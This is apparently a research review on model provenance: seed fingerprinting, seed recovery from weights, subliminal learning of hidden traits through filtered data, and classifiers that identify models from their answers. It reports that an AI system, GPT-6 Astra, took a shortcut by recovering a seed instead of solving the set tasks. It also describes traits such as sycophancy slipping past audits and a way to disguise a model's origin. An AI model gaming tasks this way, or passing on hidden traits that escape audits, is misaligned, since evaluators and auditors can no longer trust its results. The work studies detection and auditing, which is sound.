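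Someone trying to hide a model's origin could probably defeat the test without retraining. They could reorder the coordinates of the embeddings and adjust every layer to match, so that the model responded to text exactly as before. The investigator's random vectors would then be different inputs to the altered model than to the original, so the correlation should disappear. An investigator who suspected this could first align the two models' coordinates using the embeddings of tokens they share. Tong and colleagues tested fine-tuning, compression, merging and distillation, but did not test a deliberate disguise of this kind.

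### Recovering the seed itself

SeedPrints shows whether two models share an initialization, but it does not output the seed. In principle, one could generate the starting weights for every seed and test each set against the trained model. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, and the weakest hidden-vector match among the LLaMA-style networks had a p-value of 0.00056. Even if the p-values were accurate, about 2.4 million wrong seeds would match the trained model at least as well as that.

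The initialization can be recovered exactly if training has left some weights unchanged. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani reported this in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). They had given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a series of tasks in reading and repairing small networks. In some attempts, Astra worked out the seed from the weight files as a shortcut, and they excluded those attempts from the scores.

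The software had produced the initial weights with the Mersenne Twister, a common random number generator. It turned each 32-bit output z into a weight w as follows:

u = (z mod 2^24) / 2^24, w = b(2u − 1),

where b is 1 divided by the square root of the number of inputs to the node. An unchanged weight therefore reveals the last 24 bits of z. For example, if a node has four inputs, b is 0.5. A weight of −0.25 then gives u = 0.25, so the last 24 bits of z represent the number 4,194,304.

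The generator's internal state consists of 624 numbers of 32 bits, or 19,968 bits. It computes its outputs by shifting bits, selecting them and combining them with "exclusive or", which gives 1 when two bits differ. Each known output bit therefore gives a linear equation in the bits of the state. In one case Astra used 833 unchanged weights, which gave 833 × 24 = 19,992 equations. These were not enough to determine the state, because some of its bits hardly affect the outputs. Adding 31 equations that hold after every update of the generator left exactly one possible state.

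Astra then ran the generator backwards to recover the seed. This works because every step of the seeding procedure is reversible, including multiplication by an odd number with the result cut to 32 bits. For example, multiplying by 11 undoes multiplication by 3 modulo 16, because 3 × 11 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. The recovered seed is easy to verify because the right seed reproduces the unchanged weights.

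In other attempts, Astra tried one seed after another. Two of these searches ran at several million seeds per second and succeeded after 300 million and 1.2 billion trials. Three searches in another task covered all 4.3 billion seeds and found nothing.

In a language model, weight decay or shared output weights often change even the embeddings of tokens that never occurred in training, so these embeddings are not a reliable source of unchanged weights. Many language models also draw their initial weights from a normal distribution, to which the formula above does not apply. SeedPrints does not need unchanged weights, so it can still work where exact recovery fails.

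Knowing for certain that two models share an initialization would not prove copying, because two teams that use the same public code, model design and seed could start with identical weights and then train independently. Seed 42, one of the four used in these experiments, is particularly popular.

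## Do responses to noise contain what a network has learned?

Responses to noise can carry information about what a network has learned, and a second network can sometimes acquire a skill from them. The evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher's outputs picks up a trait that those outputs do not openly express. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. In the simplest experiments, the student starts from the same random weights as the teacher, an advantage that an outside observer who sees only the responses does not have.

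### Learning digits from noise

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment with 100 seeds. Their network takes pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and passes them through two hidden layers of 256 ReLU nodes. It has 13 outputs. Ten are logits for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three are auxiliary outputs, which have no assigned meaning. The experiment has five steps:

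1. Generate random weights and give them to both the teacher and the student.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labelled digits, using only its ten digit logits.
3. Send the teacher 60,000 images of random pixels and record its auxiliary outputs.
4. Train the student to match those auxiliary outputs on the same images.
5. Test the student's digit logits on real digits.

The students had never received a digit or a label, but on average they classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly. Individual students' accuracy ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%, and guessing would give about 10%.

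The auxiliary outputs are informative because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit logits. When the teacher learns digits, its hidden layers change, and its auxiliary outputs change with them. The student can match the new outputs by changing its own hidden layers in a similar way.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran several controls on a network with one hidden layer:

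| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initialization as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different initialization | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Same initialization, only the auxiliary output weights can change | 8.37% |
| Same initialization, only the hidden layer can change | 73.11% |

Two of the scores are identical because a student's digit answers depend only on its hidden layer and its digit output weights. If neither changes, the answers can't change. The skill must therefore enter through the hidden layer.

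Li and colleagues also varied the images they used to train the student to copy the teacher. Random pixels worked better than real digits, and images of a single constant value worked poorly or not at all. Li and colleagues suggest that noise activates the hidden layer in more varied ways, so the auxiliary outputs reflect more of what the teacher has learned.

### Why copying on any input can help

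Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this result. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) presents the core of the theorem for a single small step.

Let θ₀ be the shared initial weights and L the teacher's own loss, here its error on digits. The teacher takes one small step Δ in the direction that lowers L fastest:

Δ = −εg,

where g is the gradient of L at θ₀ and ε is a small positive number. Now let J be the table that lists how much each copied output changes when each weight changes slightly. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, its first step is

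s = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the student's learning rate. To compare the two steps, multiply their matching entries and add the results. This inner product is positive when the steps point less than 90 degrees apart:

Δ · s = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never steps against the teacher's direction. The effect of the student's step on the teacher's loss is about

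g · s = −(η/ε) |JΔ|² ≤ 0.

To first order, copying the teacher either lowers the student's error on digits or leaves it unchanged, even when the inputs used for copying don't resemble digits.

Suppose a network has two weights and one output, and the student is trained to copy the teacher's output. The output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 2 per unit of the second. The teacher increases the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second alone, so its output rises by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student increases the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.02. The inner product of the two weight changes is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, but it has also changed a weight that the teacher didn't.

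The theorem assumes that both networks start from identical weights, that each takes a single small gradient step, and that the student uses a suitable loss, such as squared error or the usual loss for probabilities. It does not establish how much the student will learn. If JΔ is zero, the copied outputs contain no first-order trace of the teacher's step. If the networks start from different weights, most of the initial difference between their outputs comes from those random weights rather than the teacher's training, so reducing that difference need not improve the student's digit recognition.

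Real networks are trained over many steps, which the theorem does not cover. Zhang and Chen found that a student improves as its teacher moves further from the shared weights, but only up to a point, after which it gets worse. Kitkana and Arora measured how closely the student's updates aligned with updates that would improve its digit recognition. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the aligned part from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The student's ability to recognize digits therefore came from many small gains. They needed labelled digits to find the aligned part, so someone who did not know what the teacher had learned could not have found it.

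### Which weights have to match

The student does not need all of the teacher's initial weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) replaced different parts of the student with new random weights before training. Replacing the hidden layers weakened the effect, but enough auxiliary outputs restored it. A student with a different number of hidden layers than the teacher could also learn, as could a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns.

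The output weights mattered much more. New auxiliary output weights strongly suppressed the effect, and new digit output weights kept accuracy at chance regardless of the number of auxiliary outputs. Li and colleagues call shared initialization a strict prerequisite, but their control apparently replaced all the weights at once, so it could not show which weights needed to be shared.

The digit output weights are essential because the auxiliary outputs do not depend on them. Swapping a trained teacher's output weights for 3 and 8 makes it label every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, but leaves its auxiliary outputs exactly the same for every possible image. No analysis of those outputs could tell the original and altered teachers apart. The student's digit outputs correspond to the right digits only because its digit output weights match the teacher's initial ones, which changed little during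 the teacher's training.

The auxiliary outputs therefore contain information about the teacher's hidden features, but not everything needed to turn those features into digit labels. An observer would need another source for the rest, such as the initial weights or some labelled digits.

Accuracy also depends on the number of noise images. Brockers and colleagues found that it levelled off at about 29% with 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, even with many auxiliary outputs. It reached about 83% with a single auxiliary output and far more noise images.

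Few deployed networks have auxiliary outputs, and ordinary outputs may reveal less. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then made teachers that confused trousers with sandals. Students copied only the teachers' digit logits on real digits. Small convolutional students learned almost none of this confusion, while narrow fully connected ones confused the two about 41% as often as their teachers. The experiment changed the inputs, the copied outputs and the hidden trait together, so it does not show which change caused the different result.

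### Number sequences from language models

In the language-model version, a teacher model with some preference continues lists of numbers. The researchers remove any replies that mention the preference and fine-tune a student model on the rest. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a preference for cats. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, a student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers in 2.9%, and a student trained on the biased teacher's numbers in 91.1%.

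They also varied the prompts that the teacher answered. A student trained on replies to random numbers chose cats 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for random gibberish and 34.3% for medical questions. The gibberish result is the closest to the digit experiment because those prompts are noise. But the replies probably differed in form as well as in how much they revealed, so the ranking isn't a clean comparison of the prompts.

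Many such experiments do not test what a teacher has *learned*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the teacher is the student's starting model with an added instruction such as "You love cats." The teacher's weights are unchanged, so the numbers it generates reflect the instruction. The theorem does not directly apply, because it concerns a teacher that has taken a training step.

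Experiments with fine-tuned teachers provide more relevant evidence. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The student could already count letters to some extent, and the instructions were ordinary text, not noise. Still, traces of a learned skill can evidently appear in unrelated answers.

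### Transfer between models with different initializations

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized language models, which suggested that a shared initialization was necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends that view, arguing that the teacher works much like a random network when it generates the data, so the student needs the same internal structures to connect the resulting patterns to the trait.

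Later experiments show that the condition is too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned teachers to prefer particular animals and trained students on the teachers' filtered number sequences. They used Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters and OLMo models with about a billion. Control students were trained on numbers from untuned models. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

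| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initialization only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initialization only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
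| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All ten results are far beyond chance. For Pythia models that shared neither initialization nor data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while random relabelling produced fewer than 586 such students in 95% of trials. But the median gains overstate the typical effect because they exclude students that did not beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, though this was hardly a problem for OLMo.

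Sharing a complete pretrained model helped transfer far more than sharing an initialization alone. A shared initialization gave a clear advantage in Pythia, but in OLMo, pairs that shared only their initialization did no better than pairs that shared neither initialization nor training text. Successful transfer between language models is therefore weak evidence that they started from the same weights, even though in Li and colleagues' controls it would almost perfectly distinguish digit networks that shared an initialization from those that did not.

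(The released Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in initialization turned out not to use different initialization seeds. Tang and colleagues trained two replacements for these comparisons.)

Tang and colleagues also tested a kind of copying in which the student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families. Part of this transfer has a simpler explanation than the number experiments suggest, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. In a further test, the student learned only from the teacher's most likely tokens. When 43 animal-name tokens were removed from that signal, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one, though some transfer survived when teacher and student came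 from the same model. An observer who could see the teacher's probabilities might have noticed the preference, because tokens related to the target animal were among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as before fine-tuning.

### When failed transfer is not evidence of absence

A student can fail to learn a trait that another student would learn from the same teacher. Tang and colleagues showed this with checkpoints saved during pretraining. When students learned from full probabilities, a teacher made from the step-2,000 checkpoint passed its preference to students from step 8,000 or later. Teachers from those later checkpoints had stronger preferences but passed on almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. Later students could learn from these teachers, so the responses did contain usable information that the early student could not use.

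Training settings can also hide the effect. Many experiments use LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights while leaving the original ones fixed. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports transfer at every LoRA size tested, and also when all the weights could change, provided the learning rate and amount of data were suitable. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with the simplest form of gradient descent. These findings conflict with the title of a 2026 paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Because transfer can depend on the training settings, a single failed attempt is poor evidence that the teacher's outputs contain nothing about the trait.

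### Looking for the trait without training a student

Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits without training a student. They asked language models to classify the data, and gave models the data as examples in a prompt. Neither method reliably detected the traits.

In some models, though, much of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then generated new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. For Pythia, at least, an observer could detect a change by comparing the frequencies with those from the untuned model.

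A change in the number frequencies doesn't by itself reveal that the teacher prefers elephants. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, showed how much the link between numbers and preferences depends on the model. Without using a teacher, they took lists of random numbers between 0 and 999 and calculated how training on each number would affect a particular model's choice of favourite animal. They could then change which animal the model named by excluding selected numbers from the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different seeds or data orders. A list that favours elephants in one model might therefore have little effect on another, and no universal codebook would translate such lists into preferences.

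An investigator can train a copy of the teacher's base model on the numbers and then question the copy, rather than trying to decode the numbers directly. This requires access to that base model, or at least a similar one, and questions that bring out the trait.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested when such checks work. In one experiment, students copied a teacher that favoured a company or other named entity, but the loss excluded the entity's token. The students' average probability for that token still rose to 0.40, roughly 2,500 times its original level. Madl traced this to tokens with similar output weights, which had stayed in the loss. Comparing the trained student with its base model exposed the preference, since the entity's token stood out among those whose probability had risen.

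The same kind of check failed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Madl removed the words that signal agreement or correction from the loss, but students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Four audits missed the sycophancy in two model families. No single token reveals this behaviour, because it depends on what the user has claimed.

Madl also predicted transfer before training a student, but only for small digit networks with a shared initialization. The method compares the direction of the student's first update with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved. The similarity between the two had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's later accuracy. The method requires both the initial weights and the trained teacher's weights, and anyone who has those could run the teacher on digits instead.

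## How do trained classifiers recognise a model from its answers?

A meta-classifier can often identify which language model wrote an answer if it was trained on other answers from that model. With 40 to 50 candidate models, the best methods are right more than 95% of the time. They need only black-box access, whereas a test that trains a student model needs something close to the teacher's base model. But they are much worse at detecting that an answer comes from a model they weren't trained on, and most of what they detect comes from training data, style and settings rather than random initialization.

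### Training a classifier on known models

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to several known models and label each answer with the name of the model that gave it.
2. Turn each answer into numbers, such as word counts or the output of a small language model.
3. Train the meta-classifier to predict the label from these numbers.
4. Test it on answers that it has not seen.

The difficulty of the test depends on how the new answers differ from the old ones. New answers to the same prompts under the same settings are fairly easy to recognise. Recognition is harder when the model has a different system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it.

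In closed-set recognition, the classifier picks the most likely source of an answer from a fixed list of models, even when the right one is missing from the list. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained such a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi-4, then gave it answers from Grok. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. In open-set recognition, the answer may come from a model outside the list, so the method must be able to reject every known candidate.

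### Reading a network's design from its outputs

An early version of the method inferred how developers had built a network, rather than which network it was. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained 10,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits, varying their architecture, training algorithm and share of the training data. They dropped the less accurate ones and added combinations of the rest. They then trained a meta-classifier on 5,000 of the resulting networks and used it to predict 12 attributes of 1,000 others.

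The classifier received only each network's probabilities for 100 ordinary pictures of digits. Its accuracy averaged 73.4% across the attributes, compared with 34.9% for guessing. In 90.0% of cases, it correctly identified which of seven portions of the data a network had learned from, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

Most of this information was in the less likely answers. When the meta-classifier was given only the digit that each network ranked most likely, its accuracy fell to 39.5%. With only the *least* likely digit, it was 54.4%. Accurate networks nearly all agree on the top answer, so it does little to distinguish them.

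Oh and colleagues also designed pictures to expose particular attributes of a network. They adjusted one picture until networks with max pooling tended to label it "1" and networks without max pooling tended to label it "0". The label correctly indicated whether a network used max pooling for 94.8% of new networks. Starting the search from random noise worked about as well as starting from a digit. Using 100 designed pictures raised the average accuracy across all 12 attributes to 80.1%.

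The method was less accurate on networks unlike those in its training set. After training on networks with two or three layers of each main type, the version with designed pictures kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing when tested on networks with four. *DREAM* (2023) points out that the investigator must also train the reference networks on the target's training data. Outsiders rarely have that data. Oh and colleagues also varied the random seed but did not try to predict it, so their results don't show whether the initialization was recognisable.

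### Questions that set language models apart

Training thousands of language models is too expensive for most researchers, so they collect answers from existing ones. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) collected answers from 42 model versions. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but that a single model answers consistently under different system prompts and sampling settings. From about 50 candidates, they used a simple search to choose eight questions that worked well together.

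One of the most useful questions was "Who created you?", even though the answers were often false. Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered that it was Phi. A false answer can identify a model as well as a true one if the model gives it consistently. Requests for harmful information also worked well, because the wording of refusals differs between models. With text-only access, random strings of characters seem to be weaker probes than well-chosen questions. They did poorly on their own, although they sometimes helped when combined with other questions.

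Pasquini and colleagues trained the classifier on 75 settings per model and tested it with system prompts and sampling settings not used in training. It identified the model correctly 95.3% of the time. Its accuracy was lowest on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

The open-set version turns a model's eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers and finds the most similar signature in a database. An investigator can add a new model to the database without retraining the classifier. Accuracy was 91% for models used in training and 81.2% for models that were only in the database. A separate classifier judged whether a model was in the database at all and was right just over 82% of the time. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the signatures to look for the parents of 22 modified models and identified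 the right parent for only 5.

### Why failed randomness identifies a model

Several methods from 2026 involve asking models for something random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random or favourite numbers, letters, colours, cities and similar items in four languages. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

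A model that handled this request perfectly would give each number a probability of 1% and leave the choice to the sampling step. If every model did that, their answers would follow the same distribution and couldn't be used to tell them apart. Real models heavily favour some numbers. Bruckner attributes these preferences to the tokenizer, the training text and later fine-tuning. Two models are unlikely to match in all three.

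Bruckner compared models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are two distributions of answers and M is their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose one model always answers 42, while another answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time. Their average gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and 37 a probability of 0.25, and the divergence is about 0.31. In Bruckner's data, the median divergence for a single question was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

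He also tested whether a service runs the model it advertises. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the test can be set to reject the right model 7.3% of the time and accept a wrong one at the same rate. This figure comes from comparing two halves of a single collection of answers. The test was less reliable when the reference answers came from a different hosting company.

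A longer random answer gives more evidence per query. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and calculated 57 statistics for each sequence, more than half of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators. They wanted to recognise instances, each a model together with its settings. The 237 instances came from 25 models and differed in system prompt, numerical precision and temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. Safety training had also been removed from a few.

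Richardeau and colleagues then used white-box access to check why the method works. For most pairs of words, the two words' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other less than a quarter of the time. Random sampling therefore seldom had much effect on which word came next, and the network largely determined the sequence. Changing the temperature or system prompt shifts these probabilities, so the sequence also reflects those settings.

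Poorer randomness did not always make a model easier to identify, though. Sequences of the digits 0 and 1 passed 74% of the randomness tests on average, compared with 46% for other pairs. Classifiers identified instances almost as well from these sequences (75.5%) as from the other pairs (76.1%). Sequences can evidently pass most standard tests and still contain patterns that a classifier can use.

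In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for 294 numbers between 1 and 355 in a single answer. They collected 5,036 answers. One part of their classifier uses summary statistics, such as how often each number appears, and another reads the numbers in order. The classifier was 91.3% accurate with the statistics alone and 92.7% accurate with both parts.

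The table compares closed-set results. Random guessing would be right 2.4% of the time for the first method, 0.4% for the second and 2.0% for the third.

| Method | Candidates | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 42 models | 3 | about 90% |
| | | 8 | 95.3% |
| Richardeau and colleagues | 237 instances of 25 models | 8 | 60.1% |
| | | 32 | 76.6% |
| | | 64 | 82.6% |
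| Meng and colleagues | 51 models | 1 | 92.7% |
| | | 4 | 97.1% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ. FLIPS rarely mistook one model for another, and most of its errors confused different settings of the same model. LLMmap reached only 33.4% when Richardeau and colleagues retrained it on their instances, which is unsurprising because it was designed to ignore settings.

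Meng and colleagues did not control the system prompts, generation settings or interfaces, so their classifier could have learned some of those differences instead of differences between models. Their figure for four answers also comes from 5,867 overlapping groups drawn from only 756 test answers, so it is less precise than the number of groups suggests.

Trained classifiers are weakest at open-set recognition, which means detecting that an answer comes from a model they were not trained on. Richardeau and colleagues left 10% of their instances out of training and tried to flag them as new. They caught 41% of the samples from new instances, but only 23% of all flagged samples came from new instances. At those rates, 1,000 samples with 96 from new instances would produce about 39 correct flags and 133 false ones. Most of the new instances differed from a known one in a single setting, and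 detection improved when the differences were larger.

### Models trained on identical data

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki and colleagues removed differences between models one at a time to find out which ones let a classifier tell the models apart. They gave each model the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages and let it continue for at most 512 tokens. After discarding highly repetitive texts and near-duplicates, they trained two classifiers to identify which model wrote each text. One used only token counts, while the other was a pretrained transformer that could also use word order and context.

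They began with six public models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. They then trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens of text. Each row of the table after the first compares three of these models.

| What differed between the models | Token counts | Transformer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public models: data, design and training | 49.2% | 85.0% | 16.7% |
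| Size: 0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Initialization and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% | 33.3% |
| Initialization only | 38.0% | 39.9% | 33.3% |

Most of the 85.0% accuracy probably comes from differences in training data, since accuracy was much lower when the data was the same. The tokens that best identified each model support this. Markdown headings pointed to Mistral, fragments of Chinese characters to Qwen2, and strings such as "XXXX", which often mask personal details, to the Japanese-English model Sarashina2. These look like traces of how developers selected and cleaned their text.

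Chance does not explain the effect of initialization. With 10,000 test texts, guessing would score within about one percentage point of 33.3% in 95% of tests, well short of 39.9%. The differences between the lower rows are less certain because each row depends on only three models, and another three seeds might have been easier or harder to tell apart.

Suzuki and colleagues found that data order affected token frequencies more than initialization did. Their classifier that only counted tokens still reached 38.0% when only the initialization differed, which contradicts their suggestion that initialization does not affect word frequency at all.

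They also tested checkpoints taken between 10 billion and a trillion training tokens. Accuracy declined both for models that differed in initialization and for models that differed in data order, which is consistent with the slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues observed.

### Why the seed fades from text but not from internal states

The decline does not necessarily contradict the lasting trace that Tong and colleagues found in SeedPrints, because the two experiments cover almost separate stages of training. Li and colleagues describe the trace as detectable at any time in later training, but the SeedPrints comparisons that isolate initialization end at about 10 billion tokens, where the checkpoints of Suzuki and colleagues begin.

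The experiments also measure different things. Suzuki and colleagues used ordinary web text, on which training pushes all the models towards the same predictions. Tong and colleagues used random vectors and read the logits or the final hidden vector. Generated text shows only which token the program picked, and a small shift in a token's probability usually doesn't change the pick.

The methods also differ in statistical power, because the text classifier had to name the model from a single text, while SeedPrints combines thousands of inputs. Combining texts would make even a weak text signal useful, so a decline in accuracy per text does not mean that the trace has gone. Suppose a classifier is right 39.9% of the time, and its errors are independent and evenly split between the other two models. If it classifies 1,000 texts from one model, the correct model will get the most votes more than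 99.9% of the time. If its accuracy fell to 34.3%, one percentage point above guessing, the same certainty would take about 45,000 texts.

Even with more text, the candidate models must be known in advance, because the classifier has to learn from the same models it will later tell apart. It links each text to a finished model. SeedPrints needs no such training, but it needs much more access to the models.

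### What the classifiers learn

Sun and colleagues tested which features of a text help identify the model that wrote it. They altered answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Guessing among the five models would be correct 20% of the time.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
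| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Summarized by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is thus nearly enough to identify a model. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude used "according to" and "based on" more often. The result for translations shows that content matters too, because a translation replaces all of the original words.

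Some of these habits come from pretraining data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish three collections of web text, then tested it on text written by models that had each been trained on one of those collections. The classifier often identified the right collection, although it had not been trained on any model's output.

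Fine-tuning can replace the habits, so they are unreliable evidence of lineage. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the unrelated Llama and Gemma families on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart with only 59.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier told these copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

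Suzuki and colleagues found something similar with much smaller differences. They fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained model on the same data in different orders, and their classifier identified the right copy 40.3% of the time. When the three models started from different pretrained weights and were trained on the data in the same order, it was right 40.8% of the time. A classifier's ability to tell models apart may therefore reveal very little about whether they share a base.

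### A model's name is not its strategy

A meta-classifier trained to identify models will use whatever features separate them most easily, and those features may reveal little about how a model generalizes. For example, frequent use of "certainly" has no obvious connection to whether a model judges sentences by their structure or by their shared words. The experiment with shuffled words is stronger evidence of this, because a classifier could still identify most models from text with no intact arguments or instructions.

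Naming a model can indirectly reveal how it behaves if someone has already tested it. Richardeau and colleagues have in mind a regulator who matches a deployed system to one that has passed an audit and reuses the results. But the match has to be exact. When they tested the original LLMmap on models that had been edited to stop refusing harmful requests, it generally identified them as the unedited originals. It got the model family right, but a regulator relying on it would have reused the wrong audit.

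A classifier can also separate two systems that have learned the same rules. FLIPS distinguishes copies of a single network that differ only in temperature, which doesn't affect the weights. To recognise strategies, a meta-classifier would need to train on models whose strategies are known, with a diagnostic set that separates those strategies.

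## How reliably do signatures separate related from unrelated models?

The best black-box tests of whether one language model derives from another detect more than 80% of related models on their developers' own benchmarks, while wrongly flagging about 1% of unrelated ones. On LeaFBench, a shared benchmark, black-box methods detect at most about 40% at the same false-positive rate. Few of these tests have been tried on the hardest case, a model trained separately on the same data as the original.

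A lineage test compares a known source model with a suspect model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count a suspect as derived from the source if it inherits a substantial part of the source's learned weights. This includes a fine-tuned copy, but not a separate model that only imitates the source's answers. Shao and colleagues mention that fingerprinting helped reveal that a student group at Stanford had plagiarized a model called MiniCPM.

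### Measuring the errors

A lineage test gives each pair of models a score and reports a match if the score is above a cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of related pairs that the test matches. Lowering the cut-off catches more related pairs but also matches more unrelated ones, so researchers often report the true positive rate at the cut-off where 1% of unrelated pairs match (a 1% false positive rate).

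Even a false-match rate of 1% produces many errors in a large search. An investigator who compares a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models should expect about ten false matches (1,000 × 0.01). If the collection also contains the real source, and the test recognises real sources 40% of the time, the investigator would have a 60% chance of missing it among those false matches.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a test's performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Suppose two related pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three unrelated pairs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The related pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. But a cut-off that avoids all false matches must lie above 0.7, where the test finds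 only one of the two related pairs. A test with a fairly high AUC can therefore still be of little use for making accusations.

### Results on LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench from seven pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Its 149 model instances cover 13 kinds of modification. Some change the weights, such as fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). Others change only how the model runs, such as a new system prompt or a search step that adds documents to the user's question.

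Han and colleagues compared 13 source models with the 149 instances, which gives up to 1,937 pairs. The table combines their results with those from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the ZeroPrint method.

| Method | What it compares | Access to the suspect | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal activations | White-box | 0.896 | 63.4% |
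| LLM DNA with a trained classifier | Answers to the same questions | Text | 0.806 | 29.2% |
| SetPrint | Changes in answers after misspellings | Text | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in answers after word swaps | Text | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | Answers to prompts optimized on the source | Text | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Distributions of answers | Text | 0.661 | 32.9% |
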